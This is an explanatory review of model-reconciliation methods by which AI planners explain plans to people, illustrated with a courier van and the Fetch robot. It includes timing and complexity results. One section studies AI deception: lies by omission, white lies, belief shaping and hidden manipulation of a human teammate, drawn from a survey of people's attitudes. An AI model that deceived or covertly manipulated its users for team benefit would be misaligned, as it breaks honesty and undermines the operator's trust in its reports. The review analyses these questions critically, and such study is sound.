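# How AI systems explain their plans, and which explanations people choose when communication is limited

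## Why a plan needs explaining, and what limits the explanation

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal. Planners route vehicles, schedule work and direct robots, and people often have to approve or supervise the plans. When a plan surprises those people, they want a reason for it. One approach to explainable planning is to treat the surprise as a sign that the person and the system are working from different information, and to explain the plan by correcting the person's information. Every correction takes words, time and attention, so the practical problem is deciding which corrections to include.

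### Planning models and optimal plans

A planning model describes a task in a form that a computer can search. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) sets out a version that starts from a list of facts that can each be true or false. A state specifies which facts are true. The model includes a starting state, a goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and the available actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost.

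Take a courier company whose software must get one parcel from a depot to a customer across a river. At the start the van and the parcel are at the depot, the bridge is shut for repairs, and the van is 2.6 metres tall. The goal is that the customer has the parcel. Five actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel | Van and parcel at the depot | Parcel in the van | 2 |
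| Drive over the bridge | Van at the depot, bridge open | Van at the customer's door | 10 |
| Drive through the tunnel | Van at the depot, van under 2 metres tall | Van at the customer's door | 14 |
| Drive round the ring road | Van at the depot | Van at the customer's door | 18 |
| Hand over the parcel | Parcel in the van, van at the customer's door | Customer has the parcel | 2 |

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The plan of loading, driving round the ring road and handing over has a cost of 22 minutes. An optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest cost possible in a given model. The ring-road plan is optimal because the van cannot use the bridge or the tunnel.

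### The same plan in another model

Now suppose that the dispatcher who supervises the van does not know about the repairs or the tunnel's height limit. She thinks the delivery takes 14 minutes over the bridge, 18 through the tunnel and 22 round the ring road. To her, the software's plan looks eight minutes too long, although neither she nor the software has reasoned incorrectly.

Researchers use the term mental model for the planning model that the system attributes to the person. It is an estimate, so it can differ from what the dispatcher thinks. In *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025), a framework for explanations by household robots, surprise is evidence that some knowledge is not shared. In the same framework, two sides can also know the same fact without either knowing that the other does. Software with a poor estimate of the dispatcher's knowledge could therefore use its message to explain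 the bridge when she was wrong only about the tunnel.

A system can sometimes avoid having to explain by choosing an explicable plan, one that already looks optimal or nearly optimal in the person's mental model. The courier software cannot do this because the van cannot drive either of the routes the dispatcher would prefer.

Planners could justify their plans long before anyone modelled the listener. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call the older style a "soliloquy" because the justification draws only on the planner's own model. One well-known method traces the chain of preconditions and effects from an action to the goal. For example, the van takes the ring road because the handover requires it at the customer's door, and the ring road gets it there. That is true but of no use to the dispatcher, since in her model the bridge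 gets it there too. It is more useful to an engineer hunting for a fault, who already knows the model and wants to see where a step goes wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues add that debuggers have a stake in the system and will put up with its terms.

The survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, divides the audience more finely. Algorithm designers want to see the steps of the search. Domain designers, who write the planning model, and end users get more from explanations that refer to the task. The argument against soliloquy is based on these roles and is plausible, but the 2017 paper did not test it on people. Its experiments measured the size of explanations and how long algorithms took to compute them.

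### The model reconciliation problem

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017 to treat explanation as model reconciliation, that is, correcting model differences until the plan makes sense to the person. A model difference is a single fact on which the system's model and the mental model disagree, such as the closed bridge or the missing height limit. The problem takes three inputs: the system's model, the mental model, and a plan that is optimal in the system's model. A solution is a set of corrections to the mental model. For a complete explanation, the result must satisfy

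C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

Here π\* is the system's plan and M̂ is the person's model after the corrections. The left side is the cost of π\* in M̂, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in M̂. The corrected model need not match the system's in every detail.

The dispatcher's case illustrates the equation. Before any explanation, the plan takes 22 minutes in her model and the best alternative takes 14. Once she learns that the bridge is shut, the best alternative is the tunnel at 18 minutes, and the gap falls from eight minutes to four. Chakraborti and colleagues count such a narrowing as an explanation, though an incomplete one. When she also learns about the height limit, the shortest time in her model rises to 22 minutes and the two sides of the equation are equal. If she also wrongly thought that loading took five minutes instead of two, every plan would take three minutes longer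 in her model. Both sides would then be 25 minutes, so nobody would need to correct her. The types of explanation named in the next section differ in how many such facts they include.

The dispatcher accepted that the ring road leads to the customer but doubted that it was the best way there, so showing that the plan works would not be enough.

The formulation allows only corrections drawn from facts in the system's own model, so the system can't persuade the dispatcher with an invented traffic jam. It also assumes that the system already has the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues made this assumption openly so they could concentrate on computing explanations. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects it as unrealistic for users of assistive robots, who would find it cumbersome to supply everything they believe. The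 assumption seriously limits the theory, because a message that is minimal for the wrong mental model may leave the real listener as puzzled as before.

### "Why this plan?" and "why not that one?"

The foil is the alternative that a person expected or asks about. If the dispatcher asks "why this plan?", she names no foil, so the software has to show that the ring road is at least as good as every other plan, which takes both facts. If she asks "why not the bridge?", the software only has to show that the ring road is at least as good as the bridge route in her corrected model, and one fact is enough.

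The saving may not last, because with the bridge gone, the tunnel looks four minutes faster than the ring road, and the dispatcher may well ask about the tunnel next. Sreedharan and colleagues expect explicit foils to turn an explanation into an exchange of several rounds. Whether the exchange is shorter overall depends on how many alternatives the person had in mind.

People tend to ask about particular choices. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 participants videos of plans from three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". They classed 89.9 per cent of all 168 as contrastive and local, meaning that the participant was comparing one decision in the plan with an alternative. In the most common type, with 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan rather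 than left out. In another 35, they asked why the plan used one action rather than another in a given state. The hypothesis being tested was about users who know the planning model well, so the study does not show what someone with a mistaken model would ask.

Those 75 questions also leave much for the planner to infer. "Why use the ring road, rather than not use it?" compares the plan with every plan that doesn't use the ring road. Krarup and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

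### What people expect of an explanation

The interest in foils comes largely from outside computer science. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Planning researchers have taken up three properties that he ascribes to everyday explanations:

- They are contrastive. People explain why one thing happened rather than another. Miller's example is a woman who opens a door because she is hot. That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, and a poor one if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either.
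- They are selective. People rarely expect the full cause of an event, and they pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number.
- They are social. An explanation transfers knowledge from one party to another, and the explainer shapes it around what she believes the listener believes.

The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues finds all three properties in model reconciliation. The explanation is contrastive because it compares the plan with a foil, social because it takes account of the person's mental model, and selective because it favors few corrections. The match is weakest on selection. In Miller's account, people's choice of causes is influenced by biases, including a preference for abnormal causes, whereas the 2017 algorithms count corrections, giving each equal weight. A human colleague might mention the bridge because it closed recently, but never think of the tunnel's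 long-standing height limit.

People do not always favour the shorter explanation, either. Miller describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate explanations of song recommendations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Accurate explanations that left causes out were the least popular and prompted more requests for clarification. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to be complete but also not to overwhelm the user, and Miller notes that these two recommendations are in tension.

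### Four limits on communication

"Keep it short" can mean several things, and an explanation that meets one limit may break another.

Planning theory most easily handles a limit on the number of facts. Chakraborti and colleagues ask for concise explanations, arguing that larger ones are harder for the listener to absorb, and they measure size by counting corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues describe length as only a first approximation to complexity. Counting corrections gives "the bridge is shut" the same weight as a correction that takes a paragraph to state.

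Bandwidth is how much a channel can carry. Two facts about a bridge and a tunnel fit in one text message, while a live traffic map showing the same facts needs a data connection. For explanations that point to stretches of a shared video record, Sreedharan and colleagues list bandwidth and the mental effort of following the explanation as separate burdens. Explanations in a shared vocabulary of symbols are more compact and easier to follow.

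Time limits apply to writing a message as well as reading it. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) studied how one worker hands an unfinished job to another. Participants worked under time pressure and interruptions, then wrote a report for a successor. Software combined these reports with system records, and the researchers estimated how much searching each resulting text would save a reader per token (a word or part of a word). By this estimate, texts that put outstanding needs and locations first saved more searching per token than texts that listed everything. No successor resumed the job, so the scores are only estimates of usefulness, and they account for the length of a text rather than the time it takes to read.

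An explanation is limited by how much attention the listener can or will give it. A dispatcher with forty vans on her screen may have plenty of bandwidth and time, and still not take in a fifth fact about one of them. Miller warns that a system that explains every decision unprompted risks distracting its users more and more, because they need explanations less as they come to understand the system.

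Any of these limits can work as a cap or as a penalty on each message. If the courier software may send only one fact, it cannot give the dispatcher a complete explanation, which takes two. If each fact carries a penalty instead, the software can send both when the result is worth it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) mentions channel capacity as one way to represent limited speakers and listeners, but uses a penalty. Each message has a single penalty that covers both producing and processing it, and speakers favour messages whose usefulness most exceeds that penalty. This makes the mathematics easier, but it merges the speaker's effort with the listener's. An instruction to be brief, such as participants received in the search-and-rescue experiments, is weaker than a cap because people can ignore it.

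### When the facts are not the problem

All of this assumes that a person with the right facts will see that the plan is best. In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues state the assumption that the person can compute an optimal plan as well as the planner can. That is reasonable for one parcel and three routes. But thirty customers can be visited in more than 10³² different orders, and a dispatcher with the same map as the software could still find the chosen order absurd.

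The 2020 survey uses the term "inference reconciliation" for help with this difficulty, to distinguish it from model reconciliation. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) says that most research on mental models concerns differences in knowledge, and that work on differences in reasoning ability is still at an early stage. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a participant who misjudges a plan after hearing every relevant fact may have received a good correction but been unable to work out what follows from it.

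More facts will not help that participant. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest instead letting people ask about specific alternatives, simplifying the problem, or showing an example. The software could show that the order the dispatcher expected takes forty minutes longer, which would rule out that order but not the other alternatives. To choose well among these aids, a system would have to predict how much reasoning each one requires of the listener, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet model human reasoning accurately enough.

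## One robot plan explained in several ways

Fetch is a wheeled robot with one arm. Before it drives, it must tuck in the arm and crouch (lower its torso), or it may topple over. Someone steering the robot may not realize this and may skip both steps as a waste of time. Chakraborti and colleagues used Fetch as their main example in 2017. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) uses it again in a longer account of the theory and includes a picture of a Fetch that had fractured its head in an accident.

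The example has only three model differences, so there are eight possible explanations, including saying nothing. Checking them all takes little work.

### The plan and three missing facts

The robot is standing next to a block, and its goal is to take the block to another location. In the robot's model, moving requires a tucked arm and a crouched torso. Tucking achieves both, because the robot lowers its torso to rest its arm on the base. A separate crouching action lowers the torso without tucking the arm. The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. The published example lists no costs, so we assume that each action costs 1 and the plan costs 4.

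The operator who supervises the robot lacks three facts:

- (a) Moving requires a tucked arm.
- (b) Moving requires crouching.
- (c) Tucking also makes the robot crouch.

In her model, the robot needs only three actions (picking up the block, moving and putting it down), so the tuck looks unnecessary.

### Four types of explanation

To compare two planning models, Chakraborti and colleagues turn each into a list of short statements, such as "moving has the precondition tucked arm". Each list also includes the starting state, the goal and the cost of each action. Let R be the robot's model and H the mental model, with lists Γ(R) and Γ(H). The symbol Δ denotes the statements that appear on only one of the two lists.

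A model patch explanation (MPE) contains every difference:

MPE = Γ(R) Δ Γ(H)

For the operator, this is {a, b, c}. Once she hears it, her model is the same as the robot's, so the plan must be optimal in her model too.

A plan patch explanation (PPE) contains only the differences that concern actions in the plan. If Γπ lists just the costs, preconditions and effects of those actions, then

PPE = Γπ(R) Δ Γπ(H)

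The robot's plan includes both moving and tucking, so the PPE is also {a, b, c}. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues call this the worst case for a PPE, because restricting the explanation to the plan doesn't shorten it.

The courier's dispatcher, by contrast, would get too little information. Her PPE would be empty because the closed bridge is part of the starting state and the height limit belongs to driving through the tunnel, an action that is not in the plan. She would still think the bridge was eight minutes faster. If she also had the loading time wrong, the PPE would correct only that, which would not help her.

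A minimally complete explanation (MCE) is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's model. Writing H + E for the mental model after a set of corrections E,

MCE = the smallest E ⊆ MPE for which C(π\*, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

The operator's MCE is {a}. When she knows that moving requires a tucked arm, she can't find a plan that costs less than 4.

A minimally monotonic explanation (MME) must also survive whatever else the person learns about the robot's model:

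MME = the smallest E ⊆ MPE for which C(π\*, H + E′) = C\*(H + E′) whenever E ⊆ E′ ⊆ MPE

Here E′ is E plus any combination of the remaining true facts. The plan has to be optimal for every such E′.

### All eight possibilities

The next table shows the state of the operator's model after each possible explanation. A plan is invalid if it would not reach the goal in her model, so its cost in the theory is infinite. A plan is beatable if it would work in her model but she can think of one with a lower cost.

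| Facts given | What she thinks must come before moving | Lowest cost in her model | Robot's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3 | Beatable |
| {a} | Tucking | 4 | Optimal |
| {b} | Crouching, which tucking does not achieve | 4 | Invalid |
| {c} | Nothing | 3 | Beatable |
| {a, b} | Tucking and crouching, as two actions | 5 | Invalid |
| {a, c} | Tucking | 4 | Optimal |
| {b, c} | Either crouching or tucking | 4 | Optimal, in a tie |
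| {a, b, c} | Tucking, which achieves both | 4 | Optimal |

The complete explanations are {a}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}.

True information can lower the operator's opinion of the plan. With no explanation, she thinks the robot is wasting a step. If she hears only (b), she thinks the plan will fail, because in her model the robot is still standing upright after it tucks its arm.

The same thing can happen after a successful explanation. Suppose the robot tells her (a) and she accepts the plan, but an hour later she reads (b) in the manual. She now expects the robot to tuck and then crouch, which would take five actions, and the plan she had accepted looks unsafe. She needs (c) to see that the plan was right.

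So {a} is complete but not monotonic. If she starts with {a, c}, only (b) is left to learn, and the plan stays optimal when she learns it. The same is true if she starts with {b, c} and then learns (a). No single fact is enough, so both pairs are MMEs. Chakraborti and colleagues and Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) show only {b, c} for this example, although both papers state that MMEs need not be unique.

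### When minimal explanations tie

Ties arise when different facts justify the same step. The robot has two reasons to tuck before it moves, one involving its arm and the other its torso. The operator learns about the arm from {a, c} and about the torso from {b, c}.

MCEs can also tie. If she had known (c) from the start, either (a) or (b) alone would have been enough. Sreedharan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently, so a listener may not treat tied MCEs as equivalent.

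An MCE is never longer than an MME, because every monotonic explanation is also complete. But an MME does not always contain a given MCE. For example, the MCE {a} is contained in the MME {a, c} but not in the MME {b, c}. If a robot has already given a and needs to ensure that later information won't invalidate its explanation, it must add one fact if it aims for {a, c} and two if it aims for {b, c}.

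The published choice, {b, c}, is also the more fragile of the two. It makes the robot's plan only tied for optimal, since a plan that uses crouching instead of tucking has the same cost. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, describes the aim of model reconciliation as getting the plans people compute to match the system's, but after being given {b, c}, the operator might well compute the crouching plan.

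Sreedharan and colleagues set a stricter test for questions about a foil, requiring the robot's plan to have a strictly lower cost than the foil in the corrected model. If the operator asks "why not just crouch?", {b, c} fails this test, while {a, c} passes because she then knows that the robot can't move with its arm out. If crouching had even a slightly lower cost than tucking, {b, c} would not be complete, and {a, c} would be the only MME.

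### Four requirements

Chakraborti and colleagues judge explanations against four requirements:

- Completeness: the plan is optimal in the person's corrected model.
- Conciseness: the explanation contains few corrections.
- Monotonicity: no further true correction can undo its completeness.
- Computability: the planner can work the explanation out easily.

They mark the four types as follows.

| Type | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
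|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MPE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MCE | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| MME | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

A "no" means that the type of explanation does not guarantee the property. Fetch's PPE is complete and monotonic only because it happens to include everything. It is therefore no more concise than the MPE, so the "yes" for the conciseness of PPEs seems overstated. The MPE is monotonic because it leaves nothing more to learn.

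The MME appears to satisfy every requirement except perhaps computability. But it is "concise" only in the sense that no monotonic explanation is shorter, and in a bad case the shortest monotonic explanation is the full MPE. For Fetch, the MCE contains one fact, an MME two and the MPE three, so the operator needs one more fact than the MCE provides to get an explanation that later facts can't overturn.

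Computability is uncertain because the planner has to search through sets of differences. Three differences give eight sets to consider, and ten give 1,024. For each set it examines, the planner has to find the cost of the best plan in a different model. Chakraborti and colleagues also propose an approximate MCE that replaces this step with simpler checks. This version is easier to compute but is no longer guaranteed to be complete.

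### Do all facts weigh the same?

Chakraborti and colleagues count every correction equally, but they point out that their search would work just as well if each had its own weight. Unequal weights could change the answer. Suppose that (a) takes three times as much effort to convey as (b) or (c), perhaps because the operator needs a diagram of the tucked position. Then {a} has a weight of 3 and {b, c} has a total weight of 2, so {b, c} becomes the complete explanation with the lowest total weight. The weights don't affect which sets are complete, only which of them the robot should choose. Setting the weights is difficult because it would take evidence about how listeners cope with different kinds of fact.

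The count also depends on how the model is written. By the formula above, a wrong cost counts as two differences, because the old figure must be removed and the new one added. If a model lists every journey between ten rooms as a separate action, it has ninety such actions, so not knowing (a) counts as ninety differences. Sreedharan and colleagues avoided this in their computer experiments by using general rules, so that a rule about moving counted once wherever the robot went.

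### What if the listener plans imperfectly?

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the assumption that the operator plans as well as the robot does. One is to consider only a limited number of the best plans in her model. The other is to accept a plan whose cost comes close enough to the best:

C(π\*, M̂) − C\*(M̂) < δ

Here M̂ is her corrected model and δ is the margin she will tolerate. Suppose δ is 2, so one extra action does not bother her. The tuck then needs no explanation, and the MCE is empty. But this empty explanation is not monotonic, because learning more can make it insufficient. If she learns (b), the plan becomes invalid in her model, so its cost is infinite and exceeds any finite margin.

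The MME also shrinks from two facts to one, leaving only (c). On its own, (c) gives her no reason for the tuck, but it ensures that the plan will never look invalid to her, whichever of the other facts she learns later. A robot that knew its operator was easy-going could therefore just say that tucking makes it crouch, even though this isn't an explanation under the strict definition.

A margin deals with listeners who care less about cost, but not with listeners who make mistakes in planning. Sreedharan and colleagues have evidence that the assumption fails with real people. In one of their experiments, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their map. When the plan was not optimal on their map, they asked for no explanation about 40 per cent of the time. The scoring encouraged caution, which may account for many of the unneeded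 requests. The researchers attribute the missing requests mostly to limits on people's reasoning.

Their book notes that people are not perfectly rational, but that studies have still found these explanations useful in many settings. This view is reasonable for Fetch, where the operator has only a few short plans to compare. According to the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, some later methods start from the person's foil and look for the simplest version of the model that can answer it. This gives the person less to work through.

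### Does a minimal explanation mislead?

A robot that tells the operator only (a) has worked out that she will still believe it can drive with its torso raised and that tucking affects only its arm. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue minimal explanations are "lies by omission", because such explanations may rely on a person's false beliefs to stay short. When they later discuss lying, however, they restrict the word to statements that the system knows to be false.

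*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines a lie by omission as deliberately leaving out key information about the situation without stating anything false. An MCE deliberately leaves out information, because the algorithm is designed to omit as much as it can, but whether (b) and (c) are key information depends on what the operator is going to do.

If she only has to approve the plan, they are not, because the plan is right and (a) is a true reason for it. If she is going to drive the robot herself, {a} is the safer explanation. After {a} she will always tuck the arm before moving, and the robot will crouch whether or not she knows it does. After {b, c} she may decide that crouching is enough and try to move with the arm stretched out, which the robot's design does not allow. No later fact can overturn {b, c} as an explanation of the robot's plan, but it leaves her with the more dangerous belief, because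 monotonicity doesn't cover the plans she makes herself.

Monotonicity therefore answers only part of the objection. It ensures that the operator will never feel that the robot's earlier explanation gave her the wrong idea about its plan, but she may still have false beliefs, and they may matter.

Sreedharan and colleagues also reply that people routinely simplify for each other. Doctors give patients less detail than they give colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before universities teach Einstein's. The physics example supports simplifying in general, but it is an odd defence of leaving out facts that are merely unnecessary, because relativity contradicts some of what pupils learned from Newton.

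Medicine is a closer comparison, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) examine at length in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*. A Hippocratic text tells doctors to conceal most things from the patient, and the nineteenth-century physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that patients had no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. Support for withholding information has since fallen considerably among both doctors and patients.

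An MCE leaves out facts that would not change the person's verdict on the plan. A similar argument failed in court in *Chester v Afshar* (2004), where a surgeon had not mentioned a 1 to 2 per cent risk of paralysis. The patient won without having to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati see a further difference between patients and people who work with robots. Patients know that the relationship is unequal, and they expect to regain their independence when the treatment ends. People who work with a robot have no such understanding with it.

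In the MCE's defense, every correction in it is true in the robot's model, and the full list of differences would often be too long for anyone to absorb. The objection is strongest when the listener will act on her own beliefs and weakest when she only has to say yes or no, but the definition of an MCE is the same in both cases.

### What people accept from a teammate

A planner that is allowed to leave out true facts to save words could save more by inventing false ones. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, what they thought of this. They later published a revised version of the study, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019).

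Participants looked at the floor plan of a building after an earthquake and imagined that two teammates were searching it for victims. Forty-nine of them took the part of someone with a human teammate. Fifty judged a robot's behaviour towards its human teammate. The other 48 took the part of someone whose teammate was a robot. All of them rated seven statements on a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement. The statements concerned three situations:

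- Belief shaping. One searcher tells the other that an area is clear, which is untrue, so that the other will search elsewhere.
- A white lie. A teammate asks about a roundabout route. The true explanation has to mention several piles of rubble, but the searcher could simply say that a particular door is blocked. This is false, and it would satisfy the teammate.
- Hidden manipulation. One searcher needs to get through a locked door and has no key. By blocking the teammate's path, the searcher forces the teammate to open the door and take a longer route. They exchange no messages.

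For each situation, participants first said whether the behaviour was fine, given that it helped the team or explained the plan more effectively. They then said whether it would still be fine if the teammate was likely to find out from a replay. A seventh question was about a true alternative to the white lie, in which the searcher says that the left and right blocks do not connect in the upper part of the map. The searcher might not have used this fact to choose the route.

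Chakraborti and Kambhampati reported the following reactions before any mention of a replay.

| Behaviour | Person towards person | Robot towards person | Person towards robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Divided | Divided | Divided |
| White lie | Mostly in favour | Mostly in favour | About 60% in favour |
| True summary | Over half in favour, 15% against | About 10 points more support | About 20 points more support |
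| Hidden manipulation | Ambivalent | More support | About 60% in favour |

The prospect of a replay barely changed opinions on belief shaping. It removed support for white lies, except when the teammate was a robot, and reduced support for hidden manipulation in all three groups. Across all the questions, few answers fell between agreement and disagreement. People who judged a robot deceiving a person answered much like those who imagined deceiving a person themselves. The group with a robot teammate was about ten percentage points more favourable.

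In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues conclude from the study that ordinary users are at least open to deception by a machine when it is sure to benefit the team. The evidence for this is thin. Only the 50 people in the second group judged a machine that deceived a human, and they judged it as onlookers. The most tolerant answers came from people who imagined deceiving a robot. Nobody in any group imagined being the person deceived, which is the position an operator would be in.

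The statements also assumed that the behaviour would help the team. Participants had to agree or disagree that it was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance", so they had no way to express doubt about that benefit. The questions about hidden manipulation referred to "untrue information", although the scenario involved no communication.

Each group had about fifty people, so a difference of ten percentage points on one question is about five people. The 2018 version called the 60 per cent support for manipulating a robot "significantly positive", which the 2019 version changed to "relatively more positive".

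The scenarios mentioned that bandwidth is often limited in such emergencies, but participants did not send any messages or face a limit themselves. Their answers show how they felt about a trade-off described to them, and people under real pressure might feel differently.

In the seven questions, participants never judged an explanation like {a}, which is true but incomplete, so the study can't show whether people would mind one.

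The question about the true summary comes closest, and its results are encouraging for planners that give true explanations. Participants supported the summary strongly, and it was about as short as the lie. The searcher seemed to have to choose between a long true explanation and a short false one only because the explanation had to list piles of rubble one at a time. The courier software could also give its dispatcher a summary, such as "the van can't use either of the direct routes today", which is true and covers both the bridge and the tunnel.

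Truthful explanations may also be easier for the planner to find. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a truthful system searches only among corrections that match its own model, while a system that is allowed to lie has far more changes to consider. A lie meant to help the team also depends on the system being right, and may harm the team if a sensor is faulty. Sreedharan and colleagues suspect that people would forgive an honest mistake more readily than such a lie.

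## How much shorter minimal explanations are, and what they cost to find

With ten model differences, a planner has 1,024 sets of corrections to choose from. In their 2021 journal paper, Sreedharan and colleagues describe how to search these sets for an MCE or an MME. They also measure how many facts each type of explanation leaves out and how long each takes to find.

### Starting from the person's model

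To find an MCE, the planner starts from the mental model and moves towards its own model one correction at a time:

1. It finds the cost of the best plan in the mental model as it stands. If the system's plan costs no more than that, nothing needs explaining.
2. Otherwise it creates every model that is one correction closer to its own and adds these models to a queue.
3. It takes the model with the fewest corrections from the queue and repeats the test.

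Small sets come first, so the first set that passes is an MCE.

The software first tests the courier's dispatcher's model without corrections, then with only the closed bridge added, then with only the height limit added. Each time, some other route still looks faster than the ring road. When the software adds both facts, no other route looks faster, so the search stops.

Among sets of the same size, the algorithm first tests those with corrections that affect an action in the system's plan or in the best rival plan. The dispatcher's best rival plan uses the bridge, so the algorithm tests the closed bridge before the tunnel's height limit. A correction about some other route could not change which of the two plans is faster.

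### Working back from the system's model

The search for an MME runs in the opposite direction. The planner starts from its own model, as if the person knew everything, and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely withhold. When withholding a set of facts stops the plan from being optimal, the algorithm rules out every larger set that includes those facts. The remaining facts, which the planner must explain, form the MME.

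Fetch's operator lacked three facts: (a) moving requires a tucked arm, (b) moving requires crouching, and (c) tucking also makes the robot crouch. The robot can withhold (a) or (b), but not both, because the tuck would then look unnecessary. If it withholds (c), the operator thinks the plan will fail, so the algorithm rules out every set of withheld facts that includes (c). This excludes withholding (b) and (c) together, even though (a) alone is a complete explanation. The robot can therefore withhold only one fact, and the MME contains the other two.

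Ruling out sets in this way let the algorithm examine only 32 to 128 of the 1,024 possible models in four test problems with ten differences each.

### A quicker test that can stop too soon

The approximate MCE search does not look for the best plan in each new model. It makes three checks instead:

- The system's plan reaches the goal in the corrected model.
- The system's plan costs less than it did in the person's original model, or the plan she expected no longer works.
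- Every action in the system's plan achieves something that a later action or the goal needs.

In the dispatcher's case, the ring-road plan passes all three checks once she knows that the bridge is shut. It works, the route she expected does not, and every step is needed. The software would then send her only that fact, which is a problem because the tunnel would still look four minutes faster to her.

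### How many facts the search saves

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the algorithms on three standard planning domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rover (collecting samples on another planet) and Logistics (delivering packages). They created each mental model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the system's model. The table gives the ranges over four problems per domain. The MCE times are for the exact search with the preferred ordering.

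| Domain | All differences (MPE) | Facts in PPE | Facts in MCE | Facts in MME | Seconds to find MCE | Seconds to find MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In Rover, one or two facts were enough to explain a plan, instead of ten. In Logistics, the minimal explanation was one fact shorter in two of the problems and no shorter in the other two, because most of the plans depended on nearly every fact the person was missing.

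The paper offers a rule of thumb for the sizes:

approximate MCE ≤ MCE < MME ≪ MPE

The results only partly fit this. The MCE was smaller than the MME in the four Blocksworld problems, but the same size in the other eight. The MME was far smaller than the MPE in Rover, 30 to 50 per cent of its size in Blocksworld, and identical to it in two Logistics problems.

The approximate search was also less useful than the rule suggests. In ten of the twelve problems, it found explanations of the same size as the exact search and cut the search time by at most 14 per cent. In the other two, both from Logistics, it took 36 seconds instead of about 100 and returned three facts instead of five. The smallest complete explanation in those two problems has five facts, so the three-fact explanations must have been incomplete.

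These reductions apply to people whose knowledge has random gaps. A real user might lack a whole group of related facts, such as everything about the battery, or believe things that are false. Either could make the minimal explanation longer or shorter.

### How the search time grows

In a second test on Blocksworld, Sreedharan and colleagues increased the number of differences and timed the exact MCE search, in seconds.

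| Problem | 3 differences | 5 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
| Second | 18.2 | 109.4 | 600.1 | 6,849.9 |
| Third | 4.7 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 264.2 |
| Fourth | 18.5 | 110.2 | 606.8 | 6,803.6 |

The time for the second problem rose from 18 seconds to nearly two hours, while the first still took less than a minute with ten differences. One likely reason for such gaps is the length of the explanation. The search tends to take longer when the MCE leaves out fewer facts. If the MCE has two facts out of ten, the search tests at most 56 sets before finding it. If it has five, the search may have to test 638.

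The reverse search has the opposite pattern and finishes quickly when the planner can withhold very little, which is why the Logistics MMEs took less time to find than the MCEs. In Rover, however, finding an MME took about 20 times as long as finding an MCE in three problems and about 300 times as long in the fourth, even though the explanations were the same size. The only benefit of the extra time was a guarantee that later facts would not overturn the explanation.

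Better programming probably won't remove the difficulty entirely. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, showed that the basic problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class combine two searches, here one for a set of corrections and one for a rival plan that would make those corrections fail. Computer scientists believe the hardest problems in the class are harder than NP-complete problems.

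### When the system is unsure what the listener believes

The searches described so far start from a known mental model of the listener. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) replaced that model with a set of possible models. Each point on which the system is unsure doubles the size of the set. In their example, a search-and-rescue robot is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, so it has sixteen possible models to consider.

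A conformant explanation makes the plan optimal for every possible listener. In the example, the explanation is that the robot cannot use its hands, that clearing a passage requires hands, and that a certain path is blocked. The commander already knew the second fact, but the robot could not be sure of that.

The planner builds two models instead of checking all sixteen. In the easiest, every doubtful point makes the goal easier to reach, and in the hardest, every doubtful point makes it harder. If no rival beats the plan in the easiest model, no rival can beat it in any harder one. If the plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them. With sixteen listeners, this method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for computing a separate MCE for each. With two listeners, it saved no time.

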